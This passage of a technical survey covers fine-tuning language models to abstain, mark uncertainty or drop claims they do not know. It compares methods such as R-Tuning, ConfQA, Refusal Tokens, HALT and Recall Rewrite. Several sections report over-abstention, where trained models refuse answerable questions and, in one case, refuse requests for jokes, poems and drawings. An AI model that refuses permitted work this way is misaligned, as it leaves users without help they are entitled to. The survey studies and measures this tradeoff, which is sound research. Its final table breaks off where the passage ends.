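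They scored this ranking by *average precision*, which is high when right answers rank above wrong ones. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the largest model scored 68.9 with R-Tuning on subjects it had trained on, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. But on unfamiliar topics in another dataset, the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6) than without it (78.1).

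A single answer is a noisy test of whether a model knows something. A model that guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions will be right about a quarter of the time, and each correct guess adds a training example that teaches it to answer when it doesn't know. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead sampled ten answers to each question and by default counted the question as known only if all ten were right.

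The table below shows how strict this is. It gives the chance that a question passes each test, assuming each sampled answer has the same independent chance of being right. The middle test, four right out of five, is close to the one the Meta researchers used when they reran the consistency method.

| Chance that one answer is right | Passes with 1 of 1 | Passes with 4 of 5 | Passes with 10 of 10 |
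|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 53% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 92% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.9% | 90% |

The ten-of-ten rule assigns "I don't know" as the target for about two thirds of the questions that the model gets right 90% of the time. That could be appropriate if errors do serious harm, but it gives up many correct answers, which is hard to justify for film trivia. Cheng and colleagues treat the required share of right answers as an adjustable setting. It works like the confidence threshold τ from the previous section, except that developers fix it when they build the data and must retrain the model to change it.

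The cut-off also discards information, since a question with nine right answers gets the same label as one with none. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) keep more of this information by estimating a graded knowledge score from repeated answers and using it to scale how strongly each example affects training. They still teach the model to say "I don't know" when a question is outside its knowledge.

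A model's repeated answers can be used in place of reference answers to label the data. In a second version of R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, measured how much they varied, and labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure" without checking whether any answers were right. This version generally ranked answers better than the original. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* also avoids external labels, by measuring how much the model's answers vary in meaning. These methods work without an answer key, but if a model repeats the same misconception ten times, they treat the model as certain and train it to keep answering.

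### Similar questions with opposite labels

Fine-tuning on such data reliably makes models abstain, but often on questions they could have answered. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites results from Cheng and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, which search-engine users asked. Zhu, Ma and colleagues attribute this over-abstention to two kinds of conflict in the data.

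They call the first a *static conflict*. For example, two questions about the birthplaces of minor painters may look almost identical to the model. If it happens to get one right and the other wrong, one example trains it to answer and the other to abstain, and no general rule fits both. The study's training sets had four abstentions for every answer, so a compromise between the two would presumably lean toward abstaining.

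To look for such pairs, Zhu and colleagues compared the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads a question. Many "don't know" questions had hidden states close to those of a known question. To reduce this overlap, the researchers also measured certainty, for example by how alike ten sampled answers were, and kept the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest.

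A *dynamic conflict* arises because the model changes during fine-tuning while the training labels stay the same. A question the model initially got wrong may become answerable during training, but its label still trains the model to abstain. To find these questions, the researchers ran a rehearsal, fine-tuning a copy of the model only on questions it already answered well. They then retested the copy and dropped the initially wrong questions on which it had improved.

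In the rehearsal, 69% of the MMLU questions that started below 50% correctness improved. This figure overstates how common the problem is, because any rise in the probability of the right option counted as improvement, even if the model still got the question wrong. The paper's appendix reports that on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, only 12% to 23% of the weak questions improved, depending on the length of the rehearsal. Dynamic conflict may therefore matter mostly for multiple choice.

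The filtering also did less for over-abstention than the diagnosis promised. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.8% | 33.1% | 66.8% | 33.2% |
| Labels from correctness alone | 63.9% | 21.6% | 45.4% | 13.2% |
| Both filters added | 53.3% | 9.6% | 43.5% | 10.9% |

With the filters, the model gave *fewer* right answers on both tests. It also made fewer errors, so the question is whether the exchange was worth it. If a method loses some right answers and removes some errors, it comes out ahead when τ exceeds

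right answers lost/(right answers lost + errors removed)

This follows from the threshold rule, which counts each lost right answer as a loss of 1 − τ and each avoided error as a gain of τ. The filters do better than correctness labels alone when τ is above about 0.47 on MMLU and 0.45 on TriviaQA.

Zhu and colleagues report a large gain on MMLU, from 20.4 to 34.0, on a combined score they devised. The score multiplies errors by the untuned model's ratio of right to wrong answers, then subtracts the result from right answers. For an untuned model that answered every question, this is equivalent to setting τ to its accuracy, here about 0.67. The penalty for an error is therefore larger on tests where the untuned model did well, regardless of how much the error matters.

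An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, look for doubtful labels inside the model. They grade its answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions and train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the hidden state whether the model will be right. Geometrically, the probe is a flat boundary with predicted successes on one side and predicted failures on the other. If **x** is the hidden state and **w** and *b* are the numbers the probe learns, the signed distance from the boundary is

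d = (**w**·**x** + b)/‖**w**‖

The researchers then run the probe on fresh questions and keep only the 25% farthest from its boundary. Questions on the positive side keep their reference answers, and those on the negative side get "I don't know". The discarded questions near the boundary are the gray zone. The probe was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones in the 10% of questions closest to the boundary.

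For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, training on the farthest quarter gave a combined score of 77.6 out of 100, compared with 74.6 for a quarter from the middle and 73.2 for the nearest quarter. The score is high only if the model both answers known questions and abstains on unknown ones. Labels based on one answer gave 75.0. A simpler filter, which keeps a question only if ten sampled answers are all right or all wrong, scored 76.2, higher than the 75.6 for a version of the probe method that reads the hidden state after the answer. Removing doubtful examples therefore seems to help, but there is little evidence that a probe finds them better than repeated sampling does. The probe more clearly saves compute, because after the first 10,000 questions it can classify a new one before the model generates any text. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the answers were short.

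### ConfQA

The Meta researchers kept the one-answer test but changed the questions and the prompt. They drew about 3,000 questions from DBPedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia. Each question asked for one attribute of one thing. A third concerned very popular subjects, a third moderately popular ones and a third obscure ones. Llama-3.1-70B answered the questions, and the larger Llama-3.1-405B graded the answers. Under the grading instructions, if a book's listed authors are William Shakespeare and Roma Gill, "W Shakespeare" is correct and "Roma Shakespeare" is wrong.

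If the model's answer was right, the training target was the reference answer. Otherwise, the target was "I am unsure about the answer". Every training prompt also included the instruction "Answer only if you are confident". The researchers trained for one pass through 27,000 questions, but performance peaked after about 100 steps, or about 3,200 examples, and then declined as the model overfitted.

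*ConfQA* reports tests on SimpleQA and on CRAG, a benchmark for systems that answer from retrieved material. The CRAG test used 642 questions whose answers don't change over time, and excluded questions with false premises. The model was given no documents in either test. Responses that were neither right nor wrong were abstentions. In the table, "prompt" means the instruction to answer only if confident, and every variant below the fourth row was tested with it.

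| Version of Llama-3.1-70B | CRAG right | CRAG wrong | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no prompt | 58.7% | 25.7% | 20.0% | 35.9% |
| Untuned, with prompt | 57.5% | 20.2% | 16.8% | 35.2% |
| ConfQA, no prompt | 57.0% | 23.4% | 17.3% | 26.8% |
| ConfQA, with prompt | 39.4% | 4.4% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Prompt left out of training | 46.0% | 9.8% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Reference answer to every question | 53.7% | 32.1% | 17.8% | 68.4% |
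| MMLU questions instead of DBPedia | 7.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 general training examples added | 22.4% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| R-Tuning on DBPedia | 31.6% | 13.4% | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Consistency labels on DBPedia | 20.7% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

With the prompt, ConfQA made about a sixth as many errors on CRAG as the untuned model and gave a third fewer correct answers. On SimpleQA, it eliminated nearly all the errors but abstained on 93% of the questions and gave three quarters fewer correct answers.

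The break-even formula gives the τ above which ConfQA beats the untuned model. On CRAG, ConfQA lost 19.3 right answers per hundred questions and removed 21.3 errors, so the threshold is 19.3/40.6, or about 0.48. On SimpleQA, it lost 15.1 and removed 33.8, so the threshold is about 0.31. ConfQA beats a model that always abstains only when τ is below the share of its answers that are right, which is 0.90 on CRAG and 0.70 on SimpleQA. If an error does as much harm as nine right answers do good (τ = 0.9), the fine-tuned model is therefore no better than always abstaining on CRAG and worse on SimpleQA.

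An untuned model with the same prompt is a stricter baseline, because adding a sentence to a prompt takes almost no effort. Against it, ConfQA's break-even threshold rises to about 0.53 on CRAG but falls to 0.26 on SimpleQA. The paper's summary measure, right answers minus wrong ones, corresponds to τ = 0.5. By that measure, ConfQA scores 35.0 on CRAG, while the untuned model scores 37.2 with the prompt and 33.0 without it. ConfQA's lead over the untuned model without the prompt isn't statistically significant.

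Fine-tuning made the prompt much more effective. Before fine-tuning, the prompt removed about a fifth of the errors on CRAG and almost none on SimpleQA. Afterwards, it cut the error rate from 23.4% to 4.4% on CRAG and from 26.8% to 2.1% on SimpleQA. Without the prompt, the fine-tuned model behaves much like the original, so developers can largely turn the effect on or off by including or omitting the prompt. The effect depends partly on training with the prompt. When tested with the prompt on CRAG, a model trained without it made about twice as many errors as the model trained with it, though it also kept more correct answers.

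The worst results came from changing the training questions. MMLU mixes factual recall with reasoning, and a model trained to abstain on the MMLU questions it failed then abstained on 93% of CRAG questions. The researchers suspect that the variety of tasks lowered its confidence in general. Adding 10,000 general training examples also made the model lose many right answers. The researchers attribute this to interference between learning facts from the extra examples and learning to hold back from the abstention examples.

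The paper gives a similar explanation for R-Tuning's results, since R-Tuning keeps the reference answer in the training data even when the model got the question wrong. When tested without any prompt, a model trained with R-Tuning on DBPedia had its SimpleQA errors rise to 64%, not far below the 79% for a model trained on every reference answer and tested the same way.

Consistency labels gave the lowest error rates, and their break-even threshold against ConfQA on CRAG is about 0.85. Below that threshold, ConfQA's extra right answers are worth more than the errors it adds. The team that developed ConfQA did these reruns and required four matching answers out of five, whereas Cheng and colleagues required ten right answers out of ten. The reruns are a useful comparison on one model and one set of questions, but they don't show which method is better in general.

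The training did little harm to other abilities. The MMLU score rose from 82.7% to 82.8%, and the score on a harder version of the test fell from 66.3% to 65.4%.

*ConfQA* also proposes running a web search whenever the model abstains. On CRAG, the model answered 62.3% of questions correctly when it searched only if unsure, compared with 61.1% when it always searched, and the median wait fell from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds. But errors went back up to 23.5%, because the model often answered wrongly from the search results. The paper's claim of potential accuracy above 95% assumes that every search leads to a correct answer.

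### Questions about things that do not exist

Testing a model on thousands of questions takes time, and the labels apply only to that model. One way to avoid this is to ask about things that no model could know. In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) argue that correctness labels teach a model which things it doesn't know, when it needs to learn how to recognise that it doesn't know something. In their dataset, HypoTermInstruct, the questions that the model should answer by admitting ignorance each pair a real term with an invented one, while other questions use only real terms.

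They searched for each invented term on Google, Bing and Brave and in Dolma, a large collection of training text. This cut the list from 909 terms to 676. Three large models then wrote the target answers. The researchers kept an answer only if it mentioned both terms, acknowledged that the invented one didn't exist and didn't deny that the real one did. The model learns to abstain on part of a question and help with the rest, whereas a model that replies with ConfQA's fixed sentence abstains on the whole question.

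The researchers fine-tuned base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using 100 combinations of training settings for each model. They ran each combination twice, once on general instruction data and once with about 13% of that data replaced by HypoTermInstruct, for 800 runs in total. The dataset stayed the same size, so extra training can't explain the results.

On new questions about invented terms, the median score rose by about 25 percentage points for the Gemma models but only 0.2 to 1.2 points for the Llama models. FActScore on biographies of real people rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points. This second gain is consistent but small, which suggests that learning to spot made-up terms helps a model only slightly in spotting gaps in its knowledge of real people.

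This fits the circuit Anthropic found, in which a familiar name can suppress the tendency to decline. An and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their Qwen3-8B model, which abstained on 94.5% of questions about invented entities but only 67.6% of questions that combined real concepts with a false premise.

The side effects were mostly small. MMLU fell by about 0.3 points. Safety scores fell by about 2 points in the raw models, but not significantly in the instruction-trained ones. On questions about real terms, the share of responses stating a lack of knowledge rose by 0.1 to 1.8 points. But fewer responses ignored the terms, so the share of substantive answers still went up.

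Questions that mix invented and real terms solve only part of the labelling problem. No model has learned anything about the invented terms, but much larger models wrote the training answers about the real ones, and a model with 4 billion parameters may not have learned the facts in those answers. If so, the same example trains it to say it doesn't know the invented term and to make claims about the real one that its own knowledge doesn't support.

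### Setting the abstention rate after training

All these methods fix the model's level of caution during training, so a developer who wants a different level has to change the data and train again. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, avoid retraining by starting each training response with one of two special markers, one for refusals and one for answers. When the trained model receives a question, it first computes the probability of the refusal marker. If that probability exceeds a cut-off T chosen by the developer, software inserts the marker, and the model then usually writes a refusal.

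This could implement the threshold rule if the marker's probability equalled the chance that the model's answer would be wrong. Setting T = 1 − τ would then make the model answer exactly when its chance of being right was at least τ. The experiments don't meet that condition, because Jain and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on many kinds of refusals, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and questions about the model's feelings. The marker therefore predicts whether a question resembles those categories rather than whether the answer would be wrong. Its probabilities were also imperfectly calibrated, with predicted and actual refusal rates differing by 0.27 on average.

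With a single marker, lowering T to 0.1 raised refusals in most categories, but it also made the model refuse 23% of harmless look-alike questions, up from 13%. Separate markers for each category worked better. Lowering T for only the two categories with the lowest refusal rates raised those rates from about 85% to 90% and 94%, while refusals of harmless questions rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. A developer could presumably give medical questions their own marker and a lower T, although the paper doesn't test categories based on how much an error matters.

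The marker is also not a guarantee. Of 323 responses that began with the marker for answering, 46 were refusals anyway.

The study's most useful finding for building datasets is that those look-alikes, termed contrast examples, can keep refusals from spreading to unrelated questions. The researchers wrote about 2,000 refusals of questions about events after the model's training data ended. Training on these alone raised refusals on TriviaQA, which isn't about recent events, from about 0% to 15%. Even 200 refusals had a noticeable effect. Adding one answerable question about a dated event for every refusal eliminated the spillover.

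### Wording, share, topics and difficulty

Anyone building such a dataset has to choose how to word the abstentions. A fixed sentence like ConfQA's is easy to detect and grade, but it doesn't explain what the model was missing. HypoTermInstruct's longer answers do, but checking them takes a capable grader. The prompt's wording matters too, since ConfQA's results depend heavily on using the same instruction in training and deployment.

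The share of abstentions in the training data affects how cautious the model becomes, regardless of which questions are chosen for abstention. An and colleagues held their dataset at 20,000 examples and varied the proportion that had answers. As that proportion rose, the model gave more right answers but also made more errors, most clearly on easier tests. No proportion eliminated both errors and over-abstention. Zhu and colleagues used four abstentions for every answer. If a builder keeps whatever mix the grading produces, the difficulty of the questions determines the share, so it makes sense to try several proportions and compare them at the intended τ.

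The evidence favours simple factual questions over exam questions that also test reasoning. If the questions come from one narrow area, the data should also include answerable questions on related topics, or the model will start abstaining on those too. *Don't Make It Up* finds that conventional fine-tuning on new knowledge can shift a model's internal activations and undermine its ability to express uncertainty. A company that later fine-tunes an abstaining model on information about its own products should therefore test abstention again.

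Hard examples are worth including when something the model can detect explains why their labels differ. An and colleagues throw out borderline questions, while Jain and colleagues add questions that closely resemble the ones the model should refuse, but the labels for these two kinds of question are not equally trustworthy. Whether an event happened before or after the training data ended is a definite fact, and the date in the question reveals it, so two similar questions with different labels teach the model where the line is. Whether the model gets an obscure birthplace right may depend on luck, and a similar pair whose labels reflect luck teaches it nothing useful.

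None of these experiments set a higher bar for counting a question as known when errors would do more harm, although the procedure would allow it. A developer could require ten correct answers out of ten for drug doses and six out of ten for film trivia, then train on both sets together. It is unclear whether a model would learn two levels of caution from such data or a single level in between.

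## Removing or marking unknown claims in long answers

A biography can contain thirty claims, and the model may know only some of them, so a single "answer" or "abstain" label for the whole biography is too crude. Ordinary instruction data makes the problem worse because its answers come from people or larger models and include facts that the model being fine-tuned never learned. *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen training answers. One answer cites "Klämbt, 2009" for a claim about brain cells, and Wu and colleagues think the reference is probably too obscure for a model to have learned in pretraining.

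### What happens when the model learns new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question after ten different sets of example questions. For each set they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They called a question *unknown* if none of the 170 answers was right, as was the case for 36% of the questions, and *highly known* if the most likely answer was right for all ten sets.

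The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions, each paired with its correct answer. The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best score on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown answers, and leaving them out of the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and its accuracy on new questions had fallen. The fall was larger when more of the training set was unknown. A straight-line fit described the pattern well:

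test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning only the known half gives a predicted accuracy of about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well lowers it to 36.4%. The same pattern appeared, with smaller coefficients, on seven question types absent from training.

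Much of the damage was to facts the model had known well. A model trained only on unknown answers got 95.6% of highly known test questions right when training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced answers unknown to the model with "I don't know" in a training set where such answers made up half the examples. With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36.3% of all questions correctly, compared with 43.0% under ordinary labels, while wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%. Longer training no longer lowered the accuracy of the answers it gave.

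These results come from one model and very short answers, but Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in long ones. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on LFRQA, a collection of long human-written answers full of specialised facts. The share of true claims in the model's biographies fell from 56.5% when they trained on a tenth of the collection to about 50% when they trained on all of it. After they removed the unfamiliar claims from the training answers, more data made the model more truthful, but a GPT-4o judge rated its answers less helpful.

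### Guessing or forgetting

The usual explanation for why fine-tuning can cause hallucinations is that imitating facts it doesn't know gives the model a habit of guessing. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) propose instead that learning new facts disturbs facts the model already knew. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

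Researchers trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts. Test accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed near 96% when the training set had no unknown facts.

To distinguish guessing from forgetting, the researchers taught the model the countries of made-up places. Some had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo plus Pasadena), and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model memorised both kinds completely. Learning a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million random codes lowered it by at most 4. A general habit of guessing, or a lack of room for new facts, should have lowered accuracy with the codes too. Names that were partly code gave intermediate results.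 With 10,000 new facts, the loss rose from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more like those of real cities.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's store of facts as a memory that looks up answers by the internal representation of the subject. To a first approximation, one training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score for "Greece" as Milan's country by

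η × a × (**k**_Bergadena · **k**_Milan)

Here η is the learning rate, *a* measures how strongly the step pushes towards Greece, and the last factor is the overlap between the representations of the two places. A random code overlaps less with Milan, so learning it does less harm.

This account leads to fixes that don't change the training answers. Updating only the model's attention layers, which carry information between words, kept accuracy on the test facts at 93%, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. With *self-distillation*, it learned them, and accuracy on the test facts fell by only about 2 points. For this method, the researchers saved a copy of the model after one pass over known facts, then continued training with a penalty for moving the output probabilities away from the copy's. On 15,000 ordinary instructions from the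 Alpaca dataset, accuracy fell from its peak by 7.4 points with standard training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 when only the attention layers were updated.

The evidence for forgetting is strong, but the tests cover only facts the model once knew. They can't show whether fine-tuning also teaches it to invent a birthplace for an obscure archer. The two accounts could explain different errors, in which case self-distillation would protect what the model knows about Milan, but preventing the invented birthplace would require changing the training answers.

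### Four ways to fit answers to the model

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of removing or marking unknown claims, using the same 3,468 prompts and answers from the crowd-written Open Assistant collection. Its main model was Qwen 3 4B. Two of the methods start from text the model wrote, and two start from the human answer.

**FLAME**, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model on its own answers to prompts that call for factual knowledge. A classifier picks out these prompts, and the base model (the model before any fine-tuning) answers them after seeing a few similar examples. Its answers replace the human ones. Other prompts, such as requests to summarise a text, keep the human answer. Base models hallucinate, contrary to the assumption behind FLAME that a model can only write what it knows, and their errors go straight into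 the training data.

**Evidence Rewrite**, a new method from Becker and colleagues, adds a fact check. The base model drafts an answer and then expands it. GPT-4o-mini splits the expanded answer into separate claims, checks each against passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and writes a new answer from the supported claims. If too little is left, it writes a refusal.

One version of **UNIT**, from Wu and colleagues, splits human-written answers into claims and scores the uncertainty of each from the probabilities the model gives to the claim's words. It then removes the most uncertain quarter of claims from the training data. This takes little computation, but the method removes a quarter however much the model knows. It would remove many known claims if the model knew 95% of them, and keep many unknown ones if the model knew only half.

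**Recall Rewrite**, also from Becker and colleagues, tests the model's knowledge of each claim directly:

1. GPT-5-mini splits the human answer into claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions. These always stay.
2. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions that the claim would answer.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5-mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
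5. The claim stays if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one.
6. GPT-5-mini rewrites the answer without the rejected claims, or writes a refusal if too little remains.

About 79% of the claims that needed factual knowledge passed. The rejected claims were often true. For example, one human answer correctly put dark matter at about 85% of the matter in the universe, but all ten times the model generated 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The rewritten answer omits the figure.

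The questions can also cause mistakes. The claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596 failed because each question asked for both the city and the year. The model gave the right year in nine answers out of ten but named the wrong city for three of the five questions.

Running the pipeline on the whole dataset cost about $44 in GPT-5-mini fees, or a little over a cent per example. That is affordable for a few thousand prompts, but Becker and colleagues say large instruction datasets would need a cheaper test.

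### What the methods did to biographies

The researchers asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. They checked the claims automatically and left out those that the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted. Their version of FActScore gives every refusal a perfect score. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Training answers | Refusals | FActScore | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
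|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers, unchanged | 4 | 34.1 | 36.0% | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 33.4 | 34.0% | 5,066 | about 9,830 |
| UNIT, cutting claims | 3 | 43.1 | 45.1% | 5,043 | about 6,140 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 39.9 | 42.3% | 3,663 | about 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 76.4 | 56.2% | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

FLAME gave no gain on the first test or on WildHalu, a second test covering 500 real people, products and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. This result is evidence against only FLAME's supervised step, because the comparison leaves out the preference optimisation that Lin and colleagues also used.

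Recall Rewrite has by far the highest FActScore, but UNIT's result is arguably more impressive. UNIT removed nearly a third of the unsupported claims while losing almost no supported ones and refusing no more often than the standard model. Recall Rewrite removed about 4,140 more unsupported claims than UNIT but lost about 2,480 supported ones. This trade is worthwhile if a false claim does more than 0.6 times as much harm as a true one does good. On WildHalu, where the models know more, the trade was much worse, with about 2.7 true claims lost for every false one removed.

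Recall Rewrite's FActScore is so high mainly because the model refused half the requests. Without the refusals, its average biography scores about 52, compared with 34 for the standard model. This comparison still favors Recall Rewrite, because it wrote mostly about people it knew something about. A fairer comparison uses only the 248 people for whom both models wrote a biography. For these people, the standard model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, and Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 and 8.0. The share of true claims rose from about 49% to 56%. Across all biographies it rose from 36% to 56%, so more than half of that 20-point gain came from which people the model wrote about.

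Choosing whom to write about is valuable in itself, and the choices were mostly good. Recall Rewrite refused to describe 252 people, and for 224 of them, fewer than 40% of the standard model's claims were true. One was Maja Jager, a Danish archer, whom the standard model described as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent contest.

Some refusals were plainly wrong. GPT-5-mini wrote 302 refusals into the training data, and in seven of those cases no claim had failed the test. In one of the seven, the human answer was a simple deduction about whether someone who had eaten no food had eaten pizza. Requests for a joke and for a drawing of a cat also got refusals. After training, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, and most of those prompts asked for jokes, poems or other creative writing. Developers could prevent some of these refusals with a rule that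 an answer with no rejected claims never becomes a refusal.

### Varying only the share of known claims

The methods differ in many ways besides how well they identify known claims, so Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with Recall Rewrite's labels. They used the same prompts throughout, 1,777 with answers and 302 with refusals, and changed only which factual claims stayed in the answers. All of the remaining claims were known to the model in one version, half in another, and none in the third. The third and last columns are calculated from the published figures.

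| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | FActScore without refusals | FActScore | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | about 47 | 69.9 | 51.8% | 2,679 | about 2,490 |
| 50% | 13 | about 37 | 38.7 | 39.5% | 4,268 | about 6,540 |
| 0% | 4 | about 38 | 38.4 | 39.1% | 3,680 | about 5,730 |

Raising the share of known claims in the training data from 50% to 100% increased FActScore by 31 points, but only by about 10 when refusals are excluded. Some of those 10 points probably come from the model writing about better-known people. The model trained only on known claims made about 4,040 fewer unsupported claims than the 50% model, but also about 1,590 fewer supported ones.

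Going from 0% to 50% changed the accuracy of the biographies very little. This suggests that partial clean-ups may not help much, though it is one result on one small model. The answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the 100% version, 13.8 in the 50% version and 12.6 in the 0% version, because the model already knew most of the claims, which left fewer unknown ones to use.

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose training answers contained nothing unknown went on to refuse often. A likely explanation is that the other two also trained on answers full of unknown facts, so a lack of knowledge didn't predict a refusal. This supports the behavioural account, since forgetting old facts wouldn't obviously make a model refuse less often. Adding abstentions to an ordinary instruction dataset may therefore achieve little if the other answers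 still go beyond the model's knowledge.

### Marking instead of removing

Removing a claim hides the gap from the reader. A biography with no birth date seems complete unless someone checks for the date. Several methods try to signal doubt instead.

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2026) starts from the base model's own draft, as Evidence Rewrite does. HALT splits the draft into fragments, and a larger model checks them against a reference answer or, for biographies, the person's Wikipedia article. The earlier preprint, *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025), explains that how HALT treats errors depends on the kind of answer. In a biography, one wrong fact doesn't make the next one wrong, so HALT removes only the wrong fragments. If every fragment is wrong, it writes "Unsure from here". In a mathematical solution, each step depends on the one before,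 so HALT cuts everything from the first error onwards and writes the same phrase. If a six-step solution goes wrong at step four, the training answer is the first three steps followed by "Unsure from here".

Developers can set how cautious HALT makes a model. For each prompt, they sample several drafts, rank them by accuracy, and train on the one at a chosen rank. Choosing the least accurate draft trains a cautious model, because more of that draft's fragments are wrong and get removed, while choosing the most accurate trains a more forthcoming one.

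At its most cautious setting, HALT raised the share of correct fragments in Llama3-70B's answers from 51% to 87% across biographies, mathematics, coding and medicine, but the answers were 53% as complete as those from standard fine-tuning. Averaged over models and settings, correctness rose by 15%, but the F1 score for correctness and completeness improved by only 4% over the baselines. Most of the gain in correctness was therefore offset by lower completeness. Another variant of HALT keeps the whole draft and labels the doubtful fragments "Unsure" instead of removing them.

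UNIT also has a marking version, which is the main method Wu and colleagues propose. It leaves the human answer intact and adds a closing "reflection" that lists the uncertain claims. Training on these answers had no significant effect on how truthful or helpful the main text was. The model learned to list claims with high uncertainty scores, but the list was a poor guide to which claims were false. Wu and colleagues measured this with *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of false claims listed and the share of true claims left off. Random listing scores 50%, and UNIT scored between 50.5% and 54.7%. A score of 54% could mean, for example, listing 29% of the false claims and 21% of the true ones.

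Better training alone wouldn't fix this. When Wu and colleagues applied the best possible cut-off to the uncertainty scores themselves, balanced accuracy reached only about 62%. Uncertainty scores miss errors when the model is sure of something false, as in the dark matter example.

*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, which adds a special "reject" token that readers never see. During training, the model can give this token probability when the next piece of the human answer doesn't fit its existing knowledge. When the trained model writes an answer, the token's probability counts against uncertain wording. The researchers report fewer hallucinations on six question-answering datasets with three models. SEAL needs no rewritten answers, so it is attractive where probing every claim would be impractical.

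*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) also changes the training loss, but it takes the warning signal from annotations of the data instead of from the model. Each sentence has a risk score and inherits the risk of any earlier sentence it depends on. Where a risky sentence states a fact, PRISM adds a penalty of −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the training word. The penalty grows quickly as the model becomes certain. It applies only if the training word is the model's most probable word and would remain so after the correction, so it lowers confidence without teaching a different fact. PRISM worked best when this penalty had a small weight, and a larger weight risked harming general ability.

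A model can mark doubt in ordinary language by hedging. A hedge such as "I'm about 70% sure" can express a degree of doubt, which a label like "Unsure" can't. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band et al., 2024) was an early attempt to calibrate the confidence that a model expresses in long answers. Wu and colleagues object that this line of work didn't show how to use human-written answers chosen for their helpfulness, a gap UNIT was meant to fill.

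### One biography under each method

Suppose a training prompt asks about Isla Marrin, an invented botanist, and the human-written answer is entirely true: "Isla Marrin was a Scottish botanist. She was born in Perth in 1871. She studied alpine mosses. She left her university post in 1911."

The base model writes this draft: "Isla Marrin was a Scottish botanist. She was born in Dundee in 1868. She studied alpine mosses. Her university dismissed her in 1911 for faking specimens." The model reliably recalls only her nationality and subject.

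The table shows the training answer that each method might produce. For UNIT, it assumes that only the birth details score as highly uncertain.

| Method | Training answer |
|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | The human answer in full |
| FLAME | The model's draft in full, with both errors |
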